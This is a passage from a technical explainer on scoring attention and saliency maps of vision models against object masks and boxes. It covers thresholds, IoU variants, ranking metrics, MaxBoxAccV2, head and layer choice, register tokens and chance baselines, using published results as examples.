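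The result also depends on the threshold. Caron and colleagues kept 60% of the attention mass, adding cells from the brightest down until they held 60% of the total. In the example, 20 + 18 + 12 + 10 = 60, so S has four cells. Three of them make up the whole mask, so the IoU is 3/4 = 0.75. An appendix to the same paper gives the share as 80% but lists the same scores as the main text, so one of the two percentages is presumably a mistake. At 80%, the example keeps eight cells and its IoU drops to 0.38.

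Chefer and colleagues set the threshold at the map's mean. For attention weights, this keeps every patch that receives more than an equal share. In this example the mean is 6.25, so the cell with a value of 8 joins the four selected above, and the IoU is 3/5 = 0.60.

Another rule, in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, keeps all pixels above the 70th percentile of the map. It also gives 0.60 here, but it keeps about 30% of the image whatever the object's size. Even a perfect map can score at most 0.33 for an object that covers a tenth of the image, and at most 0.50 for one that covers six tenths.

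Chefer and colleagues also report pixel accuracy, the fraction of all pixels that the thresholded map puts on the correct side:

pixel accuracy = (object pixels kept + background pixels left out) / all pixels

At the mean threshold, the example gets two cells wrong, the bright corner and the background cell in the box, for an accuracy of 14/16, or 0.88. The IoU for the same outline is only 0.60. Accuracy is higher because it also counts the eleven background cells that the threshold correctly left out, and most pictures contain plenty of easy background. A map that kept no cells would still have an accuracy of 13/16, or 0.81.

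The same credit can enter the IoU through averaging. Some evaluations compute one IoU for the object and another for the background, then take the mean. In the example, the map leaves out eleven of the thirteen background cells and no object cells, so the background IoU is 11/13, or 0.85. Averaging it with the object's IoU of 0.60 gives 0.72. The effect is bigger for smaller objects. If an object covers 1% of an image and the map misses it completely, the object's IoU is 0, but the average may still be almost 0.50.

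IoU can also be averaged over images in more than one way. Suppose the overlap is 90 pixels out of a union of 100 in one image, and 1 out of 10 in another. The mean of the two IoUs is 0.50, but adding up the overlaps and unions first gives 91/110, or 0.83, because the large object dominates. The term mIoU (mean IoU) can refer to any of these calculations, and Chefer and colleagues use it for their segmentation test without specifying what the mean is taken over. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both state whether they included the background and how they combined the images.

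### Scores that use only the ranking

Thresholds are unnecessary if the score depends only on the order of the pixels from brightest to dimmest. For relevance rank accuracy, Arras and colleagues count the pixels in the mask, K, take the K brightest pixels of the map, and compute the share that lies inside the mask:

rank accuracy = |top K pixels ∩ M| / K

The mask in the example has three cells. The three brightest cells have values of 20, 18 and 12, and two of them are in the mask, so the rank accuracy is 2/3.

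Mass accuracy is free of IoU's bias towards full coverage, but rank accuracy isn't really, although Arras and colleagues present both metrics that way. To score 1 on rank accuracy, every pixel of the object has to outrank every pixel of the background. If a model uses only a bird's head, and the head is a fifth of the bird, the pixels in the other four fifths still have to outrank background pixels to be in the top K. If S is the top K pixels, it has the same area as the mask, so its IoU is r / (2 − r), where r is the rank accuracy. This gives 0.50 in the example. The two metrics therefore always rank maps for the same image in the same order. Rank accuracy has the advantage that the mask sets the threshold, so nobody has to choose one.

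Average precision takes the whole ranking into account. Precision is the share of kept pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that are kept. Lowering the threshold one step at a time gives a series of precisions P₁, P₂, … and recalls R₁, R₂, …, and

average precision = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ

Recall rises only when the threshold reaches another cell of the object, so the formula averages the precision at those points. In the example, the first cell is background and the next three belong to the object, so the precision at those three cells is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which averages 0.64. The single background cell lowers the score this much because it ranks first. If it ranked fourth, after the whole object, the average precision would be 1.

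Chefer and colleagues report a mean of this score over their dataset. PxAP, which Choe and colleagues introduced, uses the same formula but pools the pixels of all images of a class before computing precision and recall:

PxPrec(τ) = (object pixels with s ≥ τ) / (all pixels with s ≥ τ)

PxRec(τ) = (object pixels with s ≥ τ) / (all object pixels)

Here s is a pixel's value in the map and τ is the threshold. The mean over classes is called mPxAP. For the one image in the example, PxAP is also 0.64. When many images are pooled, large objects count for more because they have more pixels, and the same threshold applies to every image. If the maps rank pixels well within each image but are bright overall in some images and dim in others, PxAP falls, whereas an average precision computed image by image would not. To reduce this problem, Choe and colleagues rescale each map so that its lowest value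 is 0 and its highest is 1.

### Drawing boxes from the map

Many datasets have only bounding boxes, and an outline compared directly with a box loses points for leaving out the background in its corners. Choe and colleagues therefore turn the map into boxes as well. Their metric, MaxBoxAccV2, starts from the rescaled map, keeps the pixels with a value of at least τ, and draws the tightest possible box round each connected group. The box that best matches the annotator's is the one that counts. An image is correct if the IoU of those two boxes is at least δ, so over N images

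BoxAccV2(τ, δ) = (number of images with best box IoU ≥ δ) / N

MaxBoxAccV2(δ) = the highest value of BoxAccV2(τ, δ) for any τ

The final score is the average of the scores at δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Each δ can have its own threshold, but that threshold must be the same for all images. It is chosen using the images being scored, so the score at each δ is the best any single threshold could achieve.

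In the example, a threshold at the cell with value 10 keeps the object's three cells and the bright corner. If cells must share an edge to be connected, these form two groups. The tightest box around the object's three cells is exactly the annotator's box, so the map that missed in the pointing game passes at all three values of δ. The peak in the corner doesn't affect the result because it has its own box, which the metric doesn't use.

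If cells that touch only at a corner also count as connected, the stray peak joins the object. The box then grows to nine cells, and the best IoU at any threshold is 4/9, which passes only at δ = 0.3. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier test, where they drew one box around everything above the threshold. An earlier version of MaxBoxAccV2 used only δ = 0.5 and only the largest connected group, on the assumption that the object is usually large.

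Choosing the best threshold for each method matters because older work often fixed it in advance. A common rule came from the paper on class activation mapping (CAM, an early way to draw maps from convolutional networks), which kept everything at or above 20% of the map's maximum. In the example, 20% of the maximum is 4, which keeps ten connected cells. The box around them is the entire image, with an IoU of 0.25. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 before applying the same 20% moves the threshold to 5.6, and the best box is perfect again. Choe and colleagues found both approaches in published work. The CutMix paper, for example, described the first, but its code used the second.

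Such differences can look like progress. On the bird dataset CUB, the reported share of images with both the class and the box right rose from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3% for a later method. Choe and colleagues gave every method the same labelled images for tuning and used scores that don't depend on a fixed threshold. Under these conditions, none of the five later methods they tested on all three of their datasets beat CAM on average. They attribute the earlier gains partly to inconsistent rules for choosing thresholds and partly to unequal use of labelled images in tuning.

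### Sharpness and stray peaks

The table below gives the scores of the original map and three altered versions. One subtracts the lowest value, 2, from every cell, which is part of rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1. Another squares every weight, which makes the map sharper. The last raises the corner's share to 90% and shrinks all the other cells in proportion. None of these changes affects how the cells rank by weight.

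| Score | Original | Minimum subtracted | Weights squared | Corner at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Mass in box | 48% | 59% | 56% | 6% |
| Mass in mask | 40% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Rank accuracy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU at 60% of the mass | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| IoU at the mean | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Pixel accuracy at the mean | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
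| Average precision | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Best box IoU, edges only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Squaring the weights raises the IoU at the mean threshold, because the background cell with weight 8 drops out. It also cuts the IoU at 60% of the mass from 0.75 to 0.25, because the two brightest cells now hold 64% of the weight and one of them is the corner. The threshold rule could therefore determine whether a sharp map or a smooth one scores higher, even if both rank the patches in the same order.

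Software for displaying maps often rescales them first, so it is easy to subtract the minimum by accident. In this example, the subtraction adds ten percentage points to the mass in the mask. Mass should be computed from the original weights, or at least in the same way for every map in a comparison.

The last column imitates a severe attention artifact, where a patch gets high attention for reasons unrelated to what it shows. The two IoUs drop to zero and the mass nearly does, but rank accuracy and average precision don't change because the corner already ranked first. The low scores are the right ones for finding where most of the attention goes, while the ranking scores are more useful for checking whether the rest of the map still separates object from background. Reporting one score of each kind would reveal the artifact.

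Such disagreements also occur with real maps. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of a method, one of which subtracts a second map. This second map is computed for an artificial "not this class" output, which uses the chosen class's weights with their signs reversed. On the same network, the version with subtraction scored 85.1% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, compared with 79.3% for the plain version. But when the maps were used to draw boxes on ImageNet images, the version with subtraction was wrong 57.0% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the plain version. The datasets differ, but a likely reason is that subtraction leaves the most distinctive part of the object and removes much of the rest, which helps to place a peak but makes it harder to recover the object's full extent.

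### Enlarging a 14 by 14 map

The example assumes that the map and the mask have the same grid. In practice, researchers usually enlarge a map of 14 by 14 weights to match a mask of 224 by 224 pixels, often by bilinear interpolation. Jalwana and colleagues calculate that 99.9% of the values are interpolated when a 7 by 7 map is enlarged to this size. For a 14 by 14 map, it is 99.6%.

Suppose an object fills exactly one patch, away from the image's edge, and the map puts all its weight on that patch. On the 14 by 14 grid, the map is perfect by every metric. Bilinear enlargement spreads the weight over a square 32 pixels wide, four times the object's area, with the highest values at the centre. Only 56% of the attention mass is still inside the mask. Thresholding at the mean lowers the IoU to about 0.25, because almost the whole enlarged square is above the mean. Keeping only the highest-valued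 pixels that together hold 60% of the mass gives an IoU of about 0.8, because those pixels are near the centre. Pixel accuracy remains above 98%, because nearly all of the image is background.

For objects smaller than a patch, the highest possible score also depends on where the object lies relative to the patch grid. If an object of 8 by 8 pixels is in the middle of a patch, no 14 by 14 map can have more than 19% of its mass inside the mask after bilinear enlargement. If the same object is centred on the corner where four patches meet, the limit is 6%. A score of 6% would therefore be the best possible in the second case but poor in the first, although the object has moved only eight pixels horizontally and eight vertically.

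The pointing game uses the highest point of an enlarged map, which generally lies at the centre of a patch. The object on the corner doesn't cover any patch centre, so it can never be hit without a tolerance. Zhang and colleagues' margin of 15 pixels extends the target to 38 by 38 pixels, which includes the centres of all four patches. But the target then has more than 22 times the object's area, so a hit shows only that the peak is near the object.

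One way to avoid interpolation is to leave the map as it is and shrink the mask to the patch grid, giving each patch the fraction of its area that the object covers. The mass in the mask is then the sum of each patch's attention multiplied by that fraction. The object that fills one patch can now score the full 100%. The small object in the middle of a patch can reach 25%, but the one on the corner is still limited to 6%, because the map has only one weight for each patch. For small objects, the highest score the grid allows for each mask is therefore worth reporting beside the actual score.

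## Running the published tests on vision transformers

Most published tests of attention maps follow one of two protocols from 2020 and 2021. Caron and colleagues used one kind of map to compare differently trained models, including their own, DINO, while Chefer and colleagues compared different kinds of map on a single model. Researchers still run tests like these. For example, *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses attention maps as segmentations to check that a new type of layer, which merges attention with the small network that normally follows it, still behaves like attention. But newer models have since replaced the ones that produced the original scores, so those scores are mainly of historical interest.

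| Setting | Caron and colleagues | Chefer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | PASCAL VOC 2012, validation set | ImageNet-Segmentation |
| Model | ViT-S: untrained, trained with labels, or trained with DINO | ViT-Base, trained with labels |
| Map | CLS attention in the last layer, best head | Six kinds, including raw attention and rollout |
| Outline | Brightest patches that hold 60% of the mass | Everything above the map's mean |
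| Scores | IoU | IoU, pixel accuracy, average precision |

### The DINO protocol

This test uses ViT-S, a smaller version of ViT-Base. ViT-S has six heads per layer and 21 million parameters. The table gives the model's IoU as a percentage.

| Patch size | Untrained | Trained with labels | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| 8 pixels | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

The untrained network's 22 is about what chance would give. If the attention is nearly even, keeping 60% of its mass keeps roughly 60% of the image. A random selection of that size would overlap an object covering a quarter of the image in 15% of the image, and the two together would cover 70%, so the IoU would be 21%. The network trained with labels therefore does only slightly better than chance, while DINO does much better.

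DINO trains on photographs without labels by giving two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, different crops of the same picture. The student learns to reproduce the output of the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher gets only large crops, but some of the student's crops cover less than half the picture, so the student has to infer the whole from a part. When Caron and colleagues left out the small crops, the score fell only from 45.9 to 45.1, which suggests that they do little to explain why the maps follow objects. MoCo-v2, SwAV and BYOL, which also train without labels, scored slightly higher than DINO, at 46.3, 46.8 and 47.8.

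A network's attention score doesn't indicate how well it classifies images. When each network labelled ImageNet pictures by finding the most similar training pictures, DINO was right 74.5% of the time and BYOL 66.6%, although BYOL had the better attention score. The network trained with labels was the most accurate, at 79.8%, but had the worst attention maps of the trained models.

Smaller patches didn't help either. Going from 16 to 8 pixels gives each map four times as many weights and makes it visibly finer. It raised DINO's accuracy from 74.5% to 78.3% but lowered all three attention scores. People who judge maps by eye would probably have expected the scores to rise.

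### The Chefer protocol

Chefer and colleagues compared their method, which combines gradients and relevance values, with five others on the same ViT-Base: raw attention, rollout, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and partial LRP. Grad-CAM, developed for convolutional networks, weights a layer's features by the gradient of the class score. LRP uses only relevance values and carries them back to the pixels, while partial LRP stops at the last attention layer.

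The published evaluation compares each map with the masks in ImageNet-Segmentation, then runs two perturbation tests on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The first test masks image pixels in order from brightest to dimmest on the map, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve indicates a better map. The second reverses the order, so a larger area is better. Both areas cover the range from 10% to 90% of pixels removed.

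| Map | IoU | Pixel accuracy | Average precision | Brightest removed first (lower is better) | Dimmest removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 61.95 | 79.70 | 86.03 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Partial LRP | 57.94 | 76.31 | 84.67 | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Rollout | 55.42 | 73.54 | 84.76 | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Raw attention | 46.37 | 67.84 | 80.24 | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.82 | 64.44 | 71.60 | 34.06 | 41.52 |
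| LRP | 32.89 | 51.09 | 55.68 | 41.94 | 43.49 |

The six maps rank in the same order by IoU as they do when the brightest pixels are removed first. Removing the dimmest pixels first changes the order slightly, moving rollout ahead of partial LRP and LRP ahead of Grad-CAM. For this model, the maps that fitted the masks better were also more faithful on the whole. This is evidence for localization scores, but it comes from one classifier and from photographs in which the labelled object is usually a good reason for the label, so a map that only found the main object would do well on both tests.

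The perturbation results in the table use the class the model predicted. When Chefer and colleagues computed their maps for the correct class instead, the two areas improved to 16.04 and 55.04. Raw attention and rollout produce the same map whatever the class, so this change can't improve their results.

Most of the new method's advantage came from weighting the attention. The method had an IoU of 59.93 when applied to the last layer alone, compared with 46.37 for raw attention from that layer. Combining all the layers added only two more points.

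Raw attention's 46.37 and DINO's 45.9 aren't comparable, and their similarity is a coincidence. The two protocols use different datasets and thresholds, and perhaps average the IoU differently. Caron and colleagues found that a network trained with labels had poor maps. Chefer and colleagues' ViT-Base was also trained with labels, but it scored higher under their protocol.

### Choosing the head

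Caron and colleagues mention the "best head" beside their example masks, but they don't state whether they chose one head for the whole dataset or a new one for each image. The choice can make a large difference to the score. Finding the best head for each image requires comparing every head with that image's labelled mask, so the same mask is used to choose the head and to score it.

A made-up example shows how much this could add. Suppose a model has six heads whose IoUs vary from image to image, independently of each other, each with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 10 points. Taking the best head for each image gives an average of about 43. A model with 12 heads that are no better would reach about 46, because there are more heads to choose from. Real heads tend to resemble each other, which makes the effect smaller, but comparing models with different numbers of heads would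 still be unfair. Choosing a single head for all 1,449 images is much safer, since luck would add only about a third of a point in this example.

The choice of head can also determine whether a model appears to find objects. Walmer and colleagues looked at BEiT, a vision transformer that learns by filling in hidden patches. When they used the best head in each layer, BEiT's attention maps overlapped with the masks about as much as DINO's did. But when they displayed the first head of the last layer for a set of sample images, only DINO's maps followed the object well.

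One remedy is to choose the head on separate images, as Choe and colleagues do when tuning thresholds. Another is to average all the heads, as more recent tests do. Averaging avoids the choice but measures something different. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) shows a photograph of several donuts in which four heads of one model each light up mainly on a donut. If the mask covers all the donuts, each of these heads misses most of it, while their average can cover all of it. But the average doesn't show whether some part of the model picks out a particular donut.

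### Choosing the layer

Both original protocols use raw attention from the last layer. Walmer and colleagues tested whether the choice of layer matters, using six ViT-Base models with 16-pixel patches. One was trained on ImageNet labels, and another, CLIP, was trained to match photographs with captions. DINO and MoCo were trained to recognise different views of the same photograph, and MAE and BEiT to fill in hidden patches. For each layer, the researchers kept 60% of the attention mass and compared the resulting outline with the masks of 5,294 images from PartImageNet.

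In all six models, the best head's IoU stopped rising between the third and sixth layers. It then stayed roughly level in the models trained without labels or captions, but fell sharply around the middle of the network in the label-trained model and CLIP. Before that fall, these two models' maps were much closer to DINO's. The test on 5,000 COCO images gave very similar curves. The DINO paper's finding that label-trained transformers don't attend well to objects therefore applies mostly to their late layers.

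Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) give exact figures for the last three layers of four ViT-Base models in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*. They averaged the attention heads and computed MaxBoxAccV2, which scores boxes drawn from the map, on 2,000 ImageNet validation images. DeiT is a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and DINOv2 is DINO's successor, trained on 142 million images.

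| Layer, counting from 0 | DINO | DINOv2 | CLIP | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 84.8 | 70.1 | 58.2 | 64.1 |
| 10 | 81.1 | 82.7 | 65.1 | 56.8 |
| 11 (last) | 79.9 | 69.8 | 68.9 | 51.6 |

With 2,000 images, sampling error is about one point, so most of these differences are real. DeiT loses 12.5 points over the last three layers, and its gap to DINO grows from 20.7 to 28.3, while CLIP gains 10.7. DINOv2 scores 12.9 points higher in the second-to-last layer than in the last. It is slightly ahead of DINO in the second-to-last layer but trails it by ten points in the last.

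No single layer suits every model or every type of map. When Chefer and colleagues applied their weighted attention to a single layer near the input, they got an IoU of only 39.06, over 20 points below the last layer. DeiT's raw attention, however, gets worse in the late layers. A fair comparison could report all layers, or choose each model's layer on separate images. Fixing the last layer in advance is also legitimate, but then the result describes only that layer, not the whole model.

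Anyone who copies a layer number should also check how the paper counts. In a 12-layer network, Chefer and colleagues count from the output and call the last layer block 1, Qin and colleagues call it layer 11, and Walmer and colleagues call it layer 12.

### Attention artifacts and register tokens

Attention artifacts cause the sharp fall in the label-trained model and CLIP. Walmer and colleagues found that a few scattered patches received much of the attention in both models' middle and late layers. The patches' positions differed between images but were nearly the same across heads and layers within an image, and had no apparent connection to the objects. Because the heads share these artifacts, averaging the heads doesn't remove them.

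The network still does useful work in the layers where artifacts appear. The label-trained model's features kept improving through these layers, and it classified ImageNet pictures most accurately from the last one, at 83.8%. Walmer and colleagues suggest, without testing it directly, that the scene has been analysed by the late layers, whose capacity goes to preparing the final answer. That would explain why the attention maps stop showing objects.

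How much an artifact hurts the score depends on the threshold. Suppose an object covers 49 of 196 patches, and each of those patches has a weight of 2, while each background patch has a weight of 1. The mean weight is 1.25, so the Chefer threshold keeps exactly the object's patches and the IoU is 1. Now suppose one background patch receives as much attention as the other 195 combined. The mean rises to 2.49, every object patch falls below it, and the IoU is 0.

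With the DINO rule of keeping 60% of the attention mass, the IoU is 0.50 with or without the artifact, even though the artifact puts half of the attention on a meaningless patch. The outline covers the whole object and an equal area of background when there is no artifact, and only the artifact and about half the object when there is one.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, by Darcet and colleagues (2024), introduced registers, a few learned tokens added to the sequence to remedy artifacts. Like the CLS token, they correspond to no part of the image, and the network can use them in place of background patches. Nozawa and colleagues use four, so a 224-pixel image has 201 tokens instead of 197. Drawing a map then requires deleting the weights on the CLS token and all four registers. The remaining weights may add up to much less than one, so a test of attention mass should state whether the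 total includes the registers.

Nozawa and colleagues trained ViT-L, a model with 24 layers and about 300 million parameters, with the DINOv2 method on ImageNet. They scored its last-layer attention on ImageNet-Segmentation, averaging the heads and using the Chefer threshold. The IoU rose from 51.94 without registers to 63.67 with them, and pixel accuracy and average precision also rose.

The improvement is not always this large. Nozawa and colleagues also tested the two versions of DINOv2 ViT-L that its developers released, one with registers and one without. Registers raised the IoU from 52.35 to 53.71, but pixel accuracy fell from 76.14 to 73.95 and average precision from 82.29 to 81.61. The researchers observed that the version without registers had only one patch that looked like an artifact and that its other patches still traced the object, which may be why registers helped less. Artifacts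 did far more damage in the examples from CLIP and from DeiT III, a later version of DeiT.

Registers don't rule out artifacts either. One of Nozawa and colleagues' models had registers and an additional training objective, and its average map over the ImageNet validation set had a bright patch in the top left corner. Its segmentation IoU was 63.65, almost the same as the 63.67 without that objective. On another test, which draws boxes from patch features, it found an object in only 42.0% of PASCAL VOC 2007 images, compared with 58.6% for the ordinary model. The two tests measure different things, so the artifact may not be the cause of the drop. Still, the average map clearly showed a problem that the segmentation score didn't, and drawing that map takes little extra work.

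### Plain attention from a different model

Nozawa and colleagues' score of 63.67 is higher than the 61.95 that Chefer and colleagues reported for their own method. Both groups used the same images and threshold, but Nozawa and colleagues used a different model and mapped plain attention, with no gradients or relevance. The score depends on the quality of both the model and the map, so the higher score doesn't show that plain attention is now the better way to draw a map.

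The table gives the IoU on ImageNet-Segmentation for several combinations of the two. The models marked "released" are public ones that Nozawa and colleagues tested without further training.

| Model | Map | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, trained with labels | Raw attention | 46.37 |
| ViT-Base, trained with labels | Rollout | 55.42 |
| ViT-Base, trained with labels | Chefer and colleagues | 61.95 |
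| DeiT III ViT-L, released | Raw attention | 38.21 |
| CLIP ViT-L, released | Raw attention | 47.06 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L with registers, released | Raw attention | 53.71 |
| DINOv2 ViT-Base with registers, released | Raw attention | 65.63 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L with registers, trained on ImageNet | Raw attention | 63.67 |
| The same with two added losses | Raw attention | 67.29 |
| DINOv2 ViT-Base with registers, trained on ImageNet | Raw attention | 68.32 |
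| The same with two added losses | Raw attention | 69.33 |

The score for plain attention ranges from 38.21 to 69.33 across these models, a spread of 31 points. The six maps that Chefer and colleagues produced from a single model had a spread of 29 points. Changing the model can therefore move the score about as much as changing the method, so a new method's score is evidence of improvement only if it beats the old methods' scores on the same model.

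Even the claim that plain attention overtook the older method depends on the metric. At the mean threshold, the attention map of the ViT-L with an IoU of 63.67 separates object from background better than Chefer and colleagues' map, but it ranks the pixels slightly worse overall, with an average precision of 85.39 compared with 86.03.

Nozawa and colleagues designed the two added losses in the table to make heads attend to different parts of an image. Neither loss needs labels, and both start by choosing a random box in a training picture. For the first, the teacher network gets only the contents of the box. The student gets the whole picture and has to match the teacher's output with only five heads active in its last layer, the ones that attend most to the box. For the second, the teacher gets the picture with the box blanked out, and the student uses the five heads that attend most to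 the area outside the box.

Either loss alone left the IoU of ViT-L almost unchanged, at 63.93 and 63.65, but together they raised it to 67.29. On PASCAL VOC, where Nozawa and colleagues merged all objects into one foreground, the two losses together raised IoU from 58.10 to 60.68. The average maps suggest how the losses work together. In the ordinary model, most heads are brightest near the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to put the subject and where even a fixed map would score well. The first loss spread the heads out, which improved accuracy near the edges but reduced it somewhat in the centre. The second improved accuracy in a ring around the centre. The combination kept most of both gains and lost less accuracy in the centre.

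Training images also affect the result. Nozawa and colleagues took the released ViT-L with registers and trained it further on ImageNet with the ordinary DINOv2 objective. Its IoU rose from 53.71 to 54.90 on ImageNet-Segmentation but fell from 55.50 to 53.07 on PASCAL VOC. A model trained on ImageNet may have a small advantage on ImageNet masks, and testing on a second dataset is an easy way to check for this.

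### Good maps and good models

The evidence suggests that a higher attention score doesn't mean a better model. In Nozawa and colleagues' tests, ViT-Base's last-layer attention maps outlined objects better than ViT-L's, with an IoU of 68.32 compared with 63.67. But when they trained a simple classifier on each model's patch features to name the object in every patch of PASCAL VOC images, ViT-L had a mean IoU of 81.13, compared with 66.82 for ViT-Base. The larger model had more usable information about which object was where.

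The two added losses also improved the maps but slightly lowered classification accuracy. ViT-L's nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.7% to 80.3%. Nozawa and colleagues suspect that ordinary training suits ImageNet better because most of its pictures have one dominant object near the centre, while their losses train the heads to cover everything else as well.

Training can even target how the maps look. In *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers*, Peruzzo, Sangineto and colleagues (2022) noted that transformers trained with labels have scattered attention. They added a training penalty for maps that break up into many small regions, because an object usually forms one or a few connected areas. The penalty improved accuracy, especially with little training data.

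One of the example pictures shows a bear standing behind a tree at the edge of a river. After the new training, the two largest regions of the map covered the bear, and the next two covered its reflection. Such a map looks more sensible than a scattered one and will usually fit a mask better, but the training rewarded connected regions whether or not they contained the evidence for the answer. A mask of the bear would count the reflection as background, though a model might reasonably use it to recognise a bear.

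The most direct test of whether object-shaped attention is useful comes from Qin and colleagues, who studied attention transfer. In this method, a new network, the student, copies the attention of a trained network, the teacher, and learns everything else from scratch. This worked with some teachers, but with others the student ended up less accurate than a network trained without transfer. Qin and colleagues measured the attention maps to find out whether poor attention explained these failures.

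Better last-layer maps did not predict successful attention transfer among the four teachers Qin and colleagues compared. DeiT had the worst maps, with a MaxBoxAccV2 of 51.6, but its attention transferred well. Transfer failed from both DINOv2 and CLIP, which scored 69.8 and 68.9. It failed because the students lacked certain components of their teachers' architecture, such as one that rescales each layer's output. When Qin and colleagues added untrained versions of the missing components to the students, transfer succeeded in every case.

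Their measurements of the students are more informative because each comparison keeps the same teacher. Adding the components raised the student's localization score from 76.1 to 83.7 with DINOv2 as the teacher, but lowered it from 72.0 to 67.9 with CLIP. With BEiTv2, a successor to BEiT, the student's attention became much worse at outlining objects, and its score fell from 68.2 to 51.6. Yet its accuracy at recognising objects rose from 1.7 points below that of a network trained without transfer to 10.2 points above.

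## Baselines a score has to beat

In Qin and colleagues' test, last-layer attention scored 51.6 for DeiT and 79.9 for DINO. DINO's maps clearly fit the labelled boxes better, but to judge whether 51.6 is a good score, we need to know what a map unrelated to the objects would score. On photographs, such a map can do surprisingly well.

### What an unrelated map scores

Suppose the labelled region covers a fraction q of the image, and we scramble an attention map so that each weight is equally likely to land on any patch. The highest weight falls in the region with probability q, so the map scores q on average in the pointing game. Every patch has the same expected weight, so the expected attention mass in the region is also q. For rank accuracy, the patches with the highest weights are a random sample, so on average a fraction q of them lie in the region.

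The mask in the 16-cell example covers three cells, or 18.75% of the image, so an attention mass of 40% is about twice what chance would give. If the object filled half the image, 40% would be below the 50% expected by chance.

*Restricting the Flow* (2020) compares explanation methods for two convolutional networks and includes random maps as a baseline. The test measured rank accuracy on 11,849 ImageNet images whose boxes cover less than a third of the picture. Random maps scored 0.167, which should be close to the boxes' average share of the image. On ResNet-50, one of the two networks, the best method scored 0.620. Gradient maps, which show how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly, scored 0.259 on the same network.

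The gradient maps beat chance at finding the object but were hardly better than random at finding what affected the output. The same paper reports a perturbation test whose score is the area between two curves, one for removing the brightest tiles first and one for removing the dimmest first. Random maps score 0 on this test, and the gradient maps scored at most 0.005 for ResNet-50. The method that localized best scored about 0.57.

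Attention mass can also mislead when a map has extreme values. ResNet-50's gradient maps had the lowest rank accuracy of any real method, but they came first when the researchers added up the values inside the box, because a few extreme pixels dominated the sum. Sharp maps also make the average score noisier. A map with all its weight on one random patch scores either 0% or 100% on each image. If objects cover 20% of the picture, the map's average score over 100 images has a standard error of four percentage points.

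Other scores have different chance levels. If a random outline covers a share k of the image and the object covers a share q, the expected IoU is roughly kq / (k + q − kq), which is close to what the untrained network scored in the DINO test. In the pointing game, a tolerance margin raises the chance level. An object of 40 by 40 pixels covers 3.2% of a 224-pixel image, but a margin of 15 pixels on every side enlarges the target to 9.8%. Many models take only the central square of a photograph as input, so q should be calculated from the cropped image, with any margin counted as part of the object.

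### Correcting for the object's size

The simplest correction divides the score by the region's share of the image. For the mask in the example, this gives 40 / 18.75 = 2.1. The bounding box has a higher raw score, 48%, but it covers 25% of the image, so its ratio is 1.9.

The ratio can't exceed 1/q, which makes it hard to compare across objects of different sizes. A perfect map of an object that fills half the picture gets 2.0, slightly less than the example map gets, even though the example map has most of its weight on the background. An object that covers 1% of the picture can reach 100, so a few small objects can dominate an average of ratios. Dividing the average score by the average share or reporting small and large objects separately reduces this problem. Another option is (score − q) / (1 − q), which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect map, whatever the object's size. It is 0.26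 for the example.

When Bach and colleagues compared the relevance inside and outside bounding boxes, they corrected for area by using averages per pixel:

μ = (average relevance outside the box) / (average relevance inside the box)

On this measure, chance is 1 and a map entirely inside the box scores 0. With the mask in place of the box, the example averages 4.6% per cell outside and 13.3% inside, so μ = 4.6 / 13.3 = 0.35. The measure has no upper limit, so one image with almost no attention inside the box can inflate the average across images.

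All these corrections assume that an unrelated map is equally likely to be bright anywhere in the image. But photographers don't place objects at random, and neither people nor models attend equally to all parts of a picture.

### Large objects in the middle of the picture

A centre baseline is a fixed map that is brightest in the middle, whatever the image or model. In the pointing game, its chosen point is always the centre of the image. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* reports this baseline beside the results for real maps, for all images and for the difficult subset with smaller objects and more than one class.

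| Map and network | PASCAL VOC 2007, all | PASCAL VOC 2007, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central point, no network | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP, CNN-S | 68.1 | 41.3 | 32.5 | 24.0 |
| Gradient, GoogLeNet | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Excitation backprop with subtraction, GoogLeNet | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

On PASCAL VOC, always choosing the centre of the image scored higher than LRP on one network. The best method beat this centre baseline by 26.1 points on COCO and by 15.6 on PASCAL VOC, although its own score was lower on COCO (53.8%, compared with 85.1%). COCO's objects are smaller and more scattered, so a hit there is better evidence that the map follows the object.

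Whether a method beats the baseline of always choosing the image's central point can depend on the software. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) reports a rerun of the pointing game with new code and a converted copy of the original VGG16 network. On PASCAL VOC, the score for simple gradients hardly changed, but deconvolution, which passes a class signal back through the network to the pixels, fell from 75.5% to 67.5%, below the central point's 69.6% in the rerun.

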